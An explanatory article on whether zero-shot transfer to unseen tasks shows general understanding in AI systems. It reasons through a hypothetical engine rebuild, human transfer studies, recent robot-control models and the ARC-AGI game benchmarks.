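# Zero-shot transfer as a test of general understanding in AI, and how many unseen tasks it would take

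## What are zero-shot transfer, held-out tasks and world understanding?

In zero-shot transfer, an AI system uses what it learned on some tasks to do a different task, without having trained on that task or seen worked examples of it. Researchers test for it because a system's success on a new task seems better evidence of ability than success on one it has practiced. Some people go further and believe that a system that can do unfamiliar tasks must understand how the world works, and that a system that can do enough of them is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), with roughly the breadth of ability that people have.

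Suppose a company trains an AI system that controls two robot arms to rebuild one model of four-cylinder petrol car engine. The system learns to strip the engine, replace the worn parts and reassemble it so that it runs. The company then tells the system to rebuild a six-cylinder engine from another manufacturer, without giving it any further training, and the rebuilt engine starts at the first attempt.

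That attempt is *zero-shot* if the system had no training on the six-cylinder engine and saw no worked examples of rebuilding one. It is *transfer* to the extent that the system used what it had learned on the four-cylinder engine. Transfer is *near* when two tasks are alike, as these are, and *far* when they share little on the surface. Using what it learned from engine repair to find out why a hospital pharmacy keeps running short of one drug would be far transfer. Both jobs involve tracing a fault back through connected parts, but nothing in the pharmacy looks like an engine.

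The six-cylinder engine is a *held-out task* if the developers used it only for testing, not for training or development. Keeping it out of development is harder, because engineers who never train on the engine can still fit their system to it by trying each new version on it and keeping whichever does best. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* describes the same problem with AI tests generally, because developers know the test set in advance and end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly.

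*Contamination* is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in the training data. A film of a mechanic rebuilding that same six-cylinder engine would count. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) cites experiments in which leading commercial models were given questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with one answer option masked, and restored it far more often than chance. Researchers who work with physical objects can guard against contamination by testing on new ones. For *RDT2* (2026), a robot-control model that learned without any robot data, the team bought a new batch of objects for the test and removed test instructions that also appeared in training. The model could then do simple jobs, such as picking up a named object, on robot bodies new to it, though the team concedes that the success rate was not high.

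People use "task" for anything from a single question to a whole trade, so counting successes requires more precise terms. An *item* is one question or trial, such as one attempt to rebuild a particular engine. A *task* is a kind of problem, such as rebuilding six-cylinder engines. A *benchmark* is a scored set of tasks or items, and a *battery* is a collection of benchmarks, perhaps one each for engines, plumbing and bookkeeping. The boundary between tasks is partly a matter of choice. The LessWrong post *The Problem with the Current State of AGI Definitions* describes a first draft of a definition that required a system to beat chance on two or more tasks, rejects it as almost trivially weak, and expresses uncertainty about how to define "tasks" at all.

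The choice affects the count. If a benchmark holds fifty engines from one product family, a system that can rebuild one can probably rebuild the rest, and the fifty results may carry no more information than two or three unrelated tasks would. That smaller number is the *effective sample size*. The *task distribution* is the population from which testers draw their tasks, with a weight for each. It could be every engine on the road, weighted by how common it is, or every kind of repair, or all paid work. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, such as mechanics given the same tools and the same amount of time. The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. A system that can search a parts catalogue has an advantage over the same model without one, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that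 existing evaluations often fail to account for such differences.

A new task can also differ in what the system has to achieve or in how the environment works. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes $g$ for the task and $e$ for the environment. The environment determines what actions do, through the probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, e)$ of the next state given the present state, the action and the environment. The task determines only what counts as success. *Task generalisation* is success when $g$ changes but the environment is familiar, as when someone asks the system to tune the old engine for economy rather than power. *Domain generalisation* is success when the environment itself works differently, so that familiar actions have unfamiliar results. An electric motor would test domain generalisation, but the six-cylinder petrol engine tests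 it only slightly, because bolts, gaskets and burning fuel behave as they did before.

### From zero-data learning to prompts

The idea predates the systems that made it well known. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) studied agents given a description of a problem and few or no examples of it, with experiments on character recognition and a ranking problem in drug discovery. *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) used the current name. In a typical example from Facebook's *What Is Zero-Shot Learning*, a system recognises a flamingo without having seen a picture of one. It might do this by learning "pink" and "long-legged" from other animals and then reading that flamingos are both. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) describes three waves of zero-shot methods: the first used hand-defined attributes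 like these, the second used generated training data, and the third used models trained on material from the whole web.

In the early experiments, researchers chose the training classes themselves, so they knew which classes the model had never seen. With web-scale training they could no longer be sure, and "zero-shot" came to describe the prompt instead of the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and defined zero-shot as giving the model an instruction in ordinary language, with no demonstrations and no change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% this way, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Part of such a gap may come from unclear instructions, since Brown, Mann and colleagues note that even people can struggle to see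 what format an answer should take without an example. They also deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task at test time or recognises a pattern from training.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) made it clearer how much this loosened the term. The team counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets appeared in five large collections of captioned images, then compared the counts with the "zero-shot" performance of 34 models that recognise or generate pictures. Performance rose by roughly the same modest amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. The pattern held after they removed from one training set the 50 million images most similar to the test images, so near-duplicates do not explain it. These are image models from 2024 and earlier, and the size of the gain could differ for current systems. Whatever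 its size, a model that has seen thousands of captioned flamingos is not doing what the early experiments tested when it recognises a flamingo in a new photograph.

The strict sense still applies where researchers control everything a model learns from. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision model trained on 868 hours of unlabelled first-person video from 34 young children. Without being shown any worked examples of depth judgements, the model could judge which of two points in a scene was farther away with over 90% accuracy. However, the researchers had written a short procedure for each kind of task that tells the model how to extract the answer. A zero-shot test excludes examples but does not limit how much help the instructions contain, so they can be a single sentence or a long manual.

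### Three senses of "understanding"

In the least demanding sense, a system understands engines if it works with them reliably. It gets the engine running even when a bolt has rusted solid or someone has left the wrong gasket on the bench. This is the sense that a test can check directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such behavioural evidence from representational evidence, which comes from reading information out of a network's internal activity, and from mechanistic evidence, which comes from altering that activity and observing what changes. For language understanding, it rates the behavioural evidence as extensive and the mechanistic evidence as sparse.

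In a second sense, world understanding means having a *world model*, which is information inside a system that can be used to predict how actions will affect its environment. A system with a world model of engines has the information to predict, before touching anything, that leaving out the head gasket will let coolant into the cylinders. Not all researchers use the term this way. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and adopts a broader definition, under which any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics may qualify.

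Aw and colleagues, for example, used their vision model to find the outlines of objects. Their procedure simulates moving one small patch of the picture, and the network predicts the rest of the scene. In the prediction, the rest of the object moves with the patch and the background stays where it was. Comparing this prediction with one made without the simulated motion gives the outline. The network had learned which things move together, and the procedure used that knowledge to find outlines, which nobody had trained the network to do.

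Many philosophers think understanding requires more than prediction. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a vast arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. Someone feeds in 641, and one domino never falls. With a perfect model of the dominoes, someone could trace the reason back from neighbour to neighbour without ever reaching the explanation a person would give, that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics, where someone can check every line of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. In physics, they follow Karl Popper in arguing that a student who can picture Bohr's electrons jumping between orbits does not understand the theory without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies.

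One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, the claim that understanding consists in having a world model stops explaining much and becomes hard to refute. That seems right about the theory, but it does not show that AI systems lack the stronger kind of understanding, which Gupta and Pruthi say they are not arguing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some of this understanding may already be visible inside language models. It distinguishes forming a concept, keeping track of changing facts, and finding a compact principle that connects facts the model would otherwise have to memorise. The last is closest to what the domino example requires.

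*General understanding*, the ability in dispute, is knowledge of how the world works that carries over to tasks of almost any kind. It adds breadth, which is separate from depth. A mechanic, for example, may know exactly why an engine has its firing order but know little about pharmacy.

### From one unseen task to general intelligence

With these terms the argument from the rebuilt engine to AGI runs as follows.

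1. The task was unseen, so the system did not memorise the answer.
2. It did not memorise the answer, so it has a model of how things work.
3. It has a model of how things work, so it will succeed on other unseen tasks.
4. If it succeeds on enough of them, it is generally intelligent.

To rule out memorisation, a test must show both that the exact task was absent from training and that the system could not have succeeded by relying on a similar one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes this difficulty in chess, where new positions are easy to produce. Playing ten random legal moves for each side and checking the result against a database will yield a position that the database does not contain. Yet many unfamiliar positions share so much structure with familiar ones that a model can succeed by adapting rules of thumb it already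 has. The same concern applies to testing a system on a six-cylinder engine after training it on four-cylinder ones, since the engines are at least as similar as those positions.

Concluding that a system has a model of the world because it did not memorise the answers assumes that nothing else could explain its success. Anthropic made a cautious version of this inference when it tested language models on simple simulated control problems, such as balancing an upside-down pendulum. It wrote that it believes these problems require reasoning about dynamics and cause and effect, "important precursors to more general physical understanding". But a controller can keep a pendulum on a cart upright by multiplying four measurements by four fixed numbers, and any understanding of physics belongs to the engineer who chose those numbers. A system might also succeed by recombining skills it already has.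 *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* describes a robot with sufficiently varied training that places an unfamiliar kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen this way. Knowing which skills to combine may require a model of kettles and kitchens, but the success alone does not establish that.

Even if the system does have a model, its success elsewhere depends on what the model covers. *Nothing from Something* (2026) gives a small example. It trained language models on arithmetic problems without zeros, except in the ones place of answers, and then tested them on problems that contained zeros. Accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind rose until it levelled off, but none of the models improved on problems with zero. The models were no larger than GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so the result is a poor guide to what today's systems can do. It does show that the same language model can pass a test made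 of new problems of a familiar kind and fail one made of a new kind of problem. Lassiter and Bent relay a similar warning about robots and other spatial systems, where competence at the scale of centimetres, as in stitching a wound, does not carry over to the scale of a city.

The last step depends on what "enough" means and how we define general intelligence. Some tests require a single well-chosen feat. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often credited to Steve Wozniak of Apple, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's home. Other definitions require breadth. *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A set of held-out tasks measures breadth only if the tasks come from a distribution that deserves the name "general" and differ enough for the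 effective sample size to be large. A thousand tasks that all involve engines would be too similar.

A tester can predict success on unseen tasks without claiming anything about the inside of the system. If the tester draws tasks at random from a stated distribution, the results can be used to estimate the success rate on the rest, just as a pollster can estimate how people will vote from a fair sample without a theory of how they think. This method doesn't use world models, but it needs many tasks, because one engine is a sample of one. A tester who could show what the system's model of engines contains, and that the system relies on it, might need only a handful of engines to be confident about the next. A prediction about pharmacies would still need evidence that the system's model covers pharmacies too.

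## What would rebuilding an unfamiliar engine show?

An inline four-cylinder engine has its cylinders in one row, while a V6 has two rows of three set at an angle to form a V. A system that can rebuild the inline four already has much of what it needs to rebuild the V6, so its success on the V6 is most informative where the two engines differ.

### What carries over to a V6

Bolts, gaskets and bearings work alike in both engines, and the broad order of the job is the same. The mechanic drains the fluids, takes off the manifolds and covers, releases the belt or chain that drives the camshafts, lifts off the cylinder head, and then removes the pistons and crankshaft. Reassembly runs roughly in reverse. The mechanic can also check clearances the same way in both. The crankshaft turns on a film of oil in a gap a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, which the mechanic can measure by squashing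 a thread of soft plastic under the bearing cap and seeing how wide it spreads. Both engines also use the four-stroke cycle, in which the crankshaft turns twice for every turn of the camshafts that open the valves.

Other things change. The V6 has two cylinder heads, and the left one may not fit on the right. Its intake manifold often sits in the valley between the two rows and bolts to both heads, so it has to come off before either head can. The belt or chain has to keep the camshafts of both heads in step with the crankshaft, and in many engines a valve will hit a piston if a camshaft is far enough out. The ignition timing differs as well. In a four-stroke engine with $n$ cylinders that fire at even intervals, one fires every $720/n$ degrees of crankshaft rotation, which is every 180 degrees in the four and every 120 degrees in the V6.

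Torque values, which specify how hard to tighten each bolt, depend on the manufacturer's choice of bolt, material and gasket, so nobody can work them out reliably from knowing how engines run. An experienced mechanic working on an unfamiliar V6 would look them up. A fair test should therefore supply a specification sheet. If the sheet were missing, a system that asked for it would show better knowledge of engines than one that guessed.

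Suppose a rebuild takes 300 steps, and 280 of them are the same for both engines. A system that only repeats its old routine will get those 280 right and still ruin the V6. Nearly all the evidence about whether the system can do more than repeat itself comes from the other 20 steps, where that routine is wrong. A tester who records only whether the engine starts will miss most of this evidence, because a system that gets one torque value wrong and a system that tries to lift a head with the manifold still attached both score zero.

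### A ladder of unfamiliar machines

The V6 is one of many machines a tester could choose. Those below range from a slightly larger engine to a machine that doesn't burn fuel.

| Test machine | What changes | What success would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger inline four | Dimensions and bolt positions | The system works from what it sees and does not replay fixed movements | Whether it knows what any part does |
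| V6 | Number and layout of parts, order of some steps | It can adapt a procedure to the way parts block or depend on one another | Whether it knows why the engine runs |
| Small two-stroke | How gas enters and leaves, and the job of the crankcase | It has some information about what parts are for | Whether that information extends beyond pistons |
| Wankel rotary | The shape and motion of almost every moving part | It can work from general facts about sealing, heat and combustion | Whether it can handle machines without combustion |
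| Sewing machine | Purpose, materials and nearly all the parts | It can use ideas such as timing and clearance in another kind of machine | Whether it knows much about anything that is not a mechanism |

With the two-stroke, a familiar action starts to have an unfamiliar result. A poor crankcase seal on the four-cylinder engine mostly causes an oil leak. Many small two-strokes draw their fuel mixture through the crankcase, so the same poor seal lets in air, which weakens the mixture and can overheat the engine or stop it running. Handling this difference successfully would be domain generalisation, which a theorem links to having a causal model of the environment. If a system took extra care to seal the two-stroke's crankcase without being told to, that would be better evidence that it knows what a crankcase is for than if it rebuilt a dozen V6s.

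The rotary engine has a three-cornered rotor instead of pistons, with a seal at each corner. Almost none of the old movements apply, but the reasons for wanting a good seal still do. The sewing machine has even less in common with a piston engine. Its hook has to catch the thread just as the needle starts to rise, and a repairer who has set valve timing might recognise the problem of keeping two moving parts in step.

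These machines do not get steadily harder. A chainsaw's two-stroke engine has far fewer parts than a V6, so a system could fail on the V6 through clumsiness and succeed on the two-stroke despite its greater novelty. To separate novelty from difficulty, a tester needs two comparison systems, one that trained directly on the new machine and one that trained on no engines at all. The share of the possible improvement that comes from the old engine is then

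$$T = \frac{s_{\text{four}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{V6}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

where each $s$ is a success rate on the V6 and the subscript names the engine the system trained on. If the three rates are 60% after training on the four, 10% after none and 90% after training on the V6, then $T$ is 50/80, or about 63%. Now suppose the system is a general model that has read a great deal about engines and manages 55% with no engine training. The same 60% now gives a $T$ of 5/35, or 14%. The engine still starts as often as before, but practice on the four-cylinder engine contributed little, and whatever the model learned earlier contributed most.

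Robot researchers have built shorter ladders of this kind. *APT* (2026) tests whether a robot can follow instructions to pick things up and put them into containers, using 110 trials across four settings. The easiest setting uses familiar objects. The harder ones add unfamiliar objects, then unfamiliar containers, then an unfamiliar room. The comparison model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, did well with familiar objects but got significantly worse as more things were unfamiliar, and sometimes grasped the wrong object. APT's own model did better in every setting. All four settings are more like the larger inline four than the two-stroke, because the job stays the same and only the objects, containers and room change.

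### Other ways to rebuild the engine

A system might rebuild the V6 by combining *shared sub-skills*, such as loosening bolts, lifting parts and seating bearings, without a model of the whole engine. The way the parts fit together determines much of the order, since nobody can lift a head while the manifold holds it down. As a control, a tester could train a second system on every separate operation at a bench, in random order, without showing it a complete engine. If the second system rebuilds the V6 as often as the first, experience with a whole engine was unnecessary.

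There is some direct evidence that recombination matters. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a robot-control model from Physical Intelligence with about five billion parameters. They trained one version without the fifth of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of training data, but the one without the varied tasks did substantially worse on short tasks for which the team had collected no data. Ai and colleagues accept that their model may succeed mainly by "remixing" skills from other situations, and argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation. That is reasonable if the goal is a robot that gets the job done. But whether a system only remixes matters for judging general understanding, because such a system should fail when the new machine needs a skill that none of its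 training supplied.

*A manual in the training data* could also explain a successful rebuild. Models that learn from the web have probably read workshop manuals for many engines, and some can apply such knowledge as well as recite it. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), for example, shows a model of a car transmission that GPT-6 Astra made in design software. Following a manual is still useful, and one forecasting question on AGI requires a system to assemble a model car from its instructions. But that is different from working out the procedure without a manual. A workshop could test for the difference by grinding off the marks that show where to align the camshafts. The published instructions would no longer work, but a mechanic who knows what the marks are for could still find the right position by measuring the height of a piston.

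The first attempt may also involve a lot of trial and error. The system could fit the timing belt, turn the crankshaft by hand, feel it bind, move the belt by one tooth and try again. Good mechanics also turn an engine by hand before starting it, so this is a fair method, but a system that relies on it may not be predicting anything. To control for this, a tester could ask the system for predictions before it touches the engine, such as which parts have to come off before the left head or what will happen if one camshaft is a tooth late, and then count how often it has to undo its own work.

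Repeated attempts can also happen before the test. Williams describes GPT-6 Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge very well with a cheap robot arm, but after five iterations. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* is an interview with the designer of a set of hard robot tasks, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. He had expected these tasks to require a sense of force. Robots passed without one because people steered them through each task hundreds of times and engineers trained a model on the recordings. The dexterity is impressive, but the result involves no transfer to an unseen task.

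### How well do people transfer what they learn?

Transfer in people is often poor. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they improved markedly, then tested them on other shapes and sizes. On different shapes of about the same size, people improved less than half as much as they had on the rectangles. Practice at judging lines of about an inch did not improve people's judgment of lines of six to twelve inches. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". For the engine, their theory predicts that the 280 shared steps will transfer and the other 20 will not.

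Charles Judd thought that this left out the effect of knowing a principle. In an experiment he reported in 1908, boys threw darts at a target under water, which looks higher than it is because light bends at the surface. Half of them had first received an explanation of refraction. With the target twelve inches down, the two groups did about equally well. When Judd moved it to four inches, the boys who knew the principle adjusted much faster. Judd published few figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the design is worth copying because changing the depth revealed a difference that the scores on the familiar task had not shown.

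In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed that people can have the relevant knowledge and still not use it. They used a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a doctor has rays that can destroy a tumour, but at full strength the rays would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten finds this solution unaided.

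In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students first memorised three stories, as if for a memory test. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it. He divides his army into small groups, sends them along different roads and has them arrive together. The students then tried the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 students who got a hint that one of the stories might help found the solution, compared with only 3 of the 15 who got no hint. The groups were very small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone. The students had memorised the general's plan minutes earlier, and most could apply it once they knew to look for it.

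By the late twentieth century, researchers disagreed about whether far transfer happened at all, partly because they meant different things by "far". Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to sort this out in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002) with a taxonomy that separates what someone transfers from the change in context. The content part covers how general the learned skill is (a fixed procedure or a broad principle), whether the study measures speed, accuracy or choice of approach, and how much the person has to remember. Someone may only have to carry out a skill that the experimenter names, or may also have to recall it and recognise that it applies. The context can differ in six ways: field of knowledge, physical place, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and form of the task, such as written or practical.

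By this taxonomy, rebuilding the V6 tests near transfer on all six counts if it happens in the same workshop, soon after training and for the same purpose. The taxonomy needs some adjustment for machines. A year's delay makes a task harder for a person but has no effect on a model whose weights stay fixed. Changing from text to action is much harder for a language model than for a mechanic who reads a manual and picks up a spanner. A hint also greatly changes what a test measures, because it removes the need to recall the right idea.

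A fair human baseline for the V6 would be mechanics who have rebuilt only four-cylinder engines, working on their first V6 with the same specification sheet, tools and time limit. V6 specialists would set the bar too high for a first attempt, and people who have never held a spanner would set it too low. The tester should run the comparison with and without hints, because a system could match people at using an idea while doing worse at thinking of it, or the other way round. The tester can match people and machines on how new the test is, but not on everything they have learned before, since a mechanic has decades of experience handling objects and a language model has read most of the web.

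Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed at far transfer without a hint, but that doesn't show that they lacked general understanding. One missed analogy is weak evidence against understanding in either a person or a machine. Success at far transfer is better evidence for understanding, provided the tester has ruled out the manual and the other routes to success.

### Familiar jobs on unfamiliar robots

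Ai and colleagues ran something close to this comparison. They had collected no laundry-folding data with a particular pair of industrial arms, which are longer and heavier than the small two-armed robots that supplied most of their folding data. π0.7 still folded T-shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten operators, who averaged 375 hours of steering robots by remote control, tried the same task without a warm-up. They had folded shirts with the small robots but never with the large arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and completed slightly more of the fold on average, 90.9% against π0.7's 85.6%.

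The match is less precise than it looks. The operators made 30 attempts between them, so an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. (Exactly 30 passes and failures can't produce a rate of 80.6%, since 24 successes give 80.0% and 25 give 83.3%, so the count or the scoring must differ a little from the description.) The paper doesn't include the robot's number of attempts. The human baseline also comes from people folding a shirt through a machine they found awkward to steer, and most adults would do far better with their own hands.

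The robot changed its technique, which simple replay would not explain. On the small robots, the operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 on the large arms gripped it from straight above, which suits their position over the table. Ai and colleagues describe this as discovering a new strategy. It could also be a recombination, because the training data included other jobs on the large arms, from which the model may have learned how such arms usually approach an object. A version trained without any data from the large arms would help distinguish these explanations, though it might be unable to move the arms.

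The self-driving company Waabi (2026) makes a similar claim about lorries. It reports that its driving system, trained only on the Peterbilt 579, drove a Volvo VNL on highways and city streets "from the very first mile", with no new data or further training. The Volvo had different sensors, controls and dimensions. Waabi gives no mileage, number of trips or failure rate, so readers can't tell how reliable the transfer was. It is also near transfer, since both vehicles are heavy lorries and the rules of the road don't change. On the ladder of machines, it belongs with the larger inline four, or perhaps the V6 if the controls differ enough.

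### New jobs, with and without help

Physical Intelligence's best-known example of a new job is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company's π0.7 model couldn't do it from a single instruction. Ai and colleagues write that just asking for a long unseen task "would not work", since these tasks have several stages and can take up to five minutes. π0.7 succeeded much more often than earlier models when a person talked it through the stages, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The paper shows the scores only in charts and does not state the number of attempts.

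In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the coach did the recalling and recognising, and the robot only had to carry out each step. Ai and colleagues later used coaching sessions to train a second model to give the instructions. With this model in place of the coach, the robot performed roughly as well as before. But the combined system had by then trained on the task, so the test was no longer zero-shot.

The air fryer was also not completely new. Ai and colleagues say that similar appliances appear in their videos of people and in data from other laboratories. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* reports that the team found two relevant episodes, in which a different robot pushed an air fryer shut and another put a plastic bottle inside one. The robot being tested had to open the fryer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the fryer. Two episodes are far too few to teach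 the whole job, but they cover the last two steps. The team concedes that with so much data it can't say for certain which tasks were unseen.

Shorter jobs needed less help. Without any coaching, π0.7 pushed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker and wiped a pair of headphones, although nobody had collected data for these tasks. Ai and colleagues put its success rate at 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), fairly describes the results as "the first signs of compositional generalization".

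In another test, the robot had to take food from a microwave and put it in a fridge, though its training data only showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave. It depended on a separate image-generating model that drew what the scene should look like a few seconds later. That model was trained on images and videos from the web, so some of the knowledge behind the robot's success came from outside the part that moves its arms. A test of the combined system can't show which knowledge came from which part.

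*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), from the robotics company Generalist AI, reports a test in which the model GEN-1.5 received a 3-to-12-second recording of someone doing a task, then attempted the task with no change to its weights. Its average success rate over ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, was 59%, rising to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations per task. Generalist AI doesn't give the number of attempts behind either figure. Even the 59% is a one-shot result, not a zero-shot one, because the model sees a demonstration of the task, though a single short recording is very little help by the standards of robotics.

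One of the company's examples comes closer to the harder machines on the ladder. People spent five minutes showing the model how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave it a dustpan instead. The model used a different method, lifting the block with the dustpan and tipping it into the bowl. Generalist AI searched nearly 1.9 million training scenes for similar activities and found only scenes that bore little resemblance. More laboratories should run this useful check, but the search matched written descriptions, and Ai and colleagues warn that a related skill may be in the data under another label. The company also selected this example and gave no count of the times the model failed to find a use for the dustpan.

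Even these modest rates are a large advance. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5*, an earlier robot model, succeeded with unfamiliar objects 15% of the time zero-shot, and its predecessor never succeeded. Success rose to 55% after the team also trained the model on videos of people with those objects, which suggests that a little prior exposure can help a lot.

### Language models at the controls

Some of the best robot controllers are now language models that were not built for the job. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, with ten scored attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The task closest to engine work was fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, and Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. This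 was not zero-shot either, because each model first had five practice attempts per task and could keep any notes and code it wrote, though the scored attempts used new rooms, layouts and task details.

The successes are concentrated in a few tasks. Astra was also perfect at playing a tune on a toy piano and adding on an abacus, and every model completed every walking attempt. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, which leaves 21 out of 60 on the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. A hundred attempts at ten tasks give a good estimate of how Astra does on those ten, but a much rougher one of how it would do on an eleventh, because success depends so much on the task.

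Results with real robots are lower but rising quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports a test by the robotics company XDOF in which two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the best system succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier. On tasks that need precision, which matter most for engines, systems made no measurable progress in the year to August 2026 and then improved sharply.

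How a language model connects to the robot also affects the result. Before these newer models appeared, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. If a language model rebuilt the V6 through such a controller, the tester would have to check what the controller had been trained to do, as well as what text the language model had been trained on.

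A full engine rebuild is also harder because it takes far more steps than loading an air fryer. If a robot had a 99% chance of getting each of 300 steps right and could never correct a mistake, it would finish the engine only about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 74% of the time. Mechanics make mistakes too, but they usually notice a dropped washer or a crossed thread and fix it. GEN-1.5 shows some of this ability. For instance, it used its free hand to remove a toy brick stuck to its fingertips.

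## What happened when AI systems faced games they had never seen?

Testing robots is slow, and a laboratory can buy only a limited number of objects to test them with. Video games are cheaper to test with. A computer can run the same game thousands of times, and a designer can invent a new one with rules that no AI system has seen. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 such puzzle games, came out in March 2026, when the best AI models scored below 1%. By September, one model had scored 99.9%.

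### New levels of familiar games

Earlier experiments tested agents on new levels of the same game, which is much easier than playing a new game. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the team could train agents on a fixed number of levels and test them on others. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success. Agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and some of this gap remained even with 16,000 training levels.

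Cobbe and colleagues then built Procgen, a set of 16 games that also have generated levels. In some of the games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on old ones. People need far fewer, but they bring years of experience with falling objects and solid walls, and these agents started with none. A new CoinRun level is like the larger inline four, because the layout changes under the same rules.

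### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can increase skill by adding training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. This definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two systems rebuild the V6 equally well, but one practised on three engines and the other on three million simulated ones. If they started with the same knowledge, Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

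Chollet published a set of puzzles with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the best models had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

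### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third test replaces puzzles with games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. They rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

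Each game has at least six levels. The first level is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player must cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a second mirror line that the player can move.

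ARC Prize made 25 of the games public, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in them. ARC Prize keeps another 55 games semi-private, for testing commercial models on their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and used only for a competition. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so practising on the public set should be of limited use.

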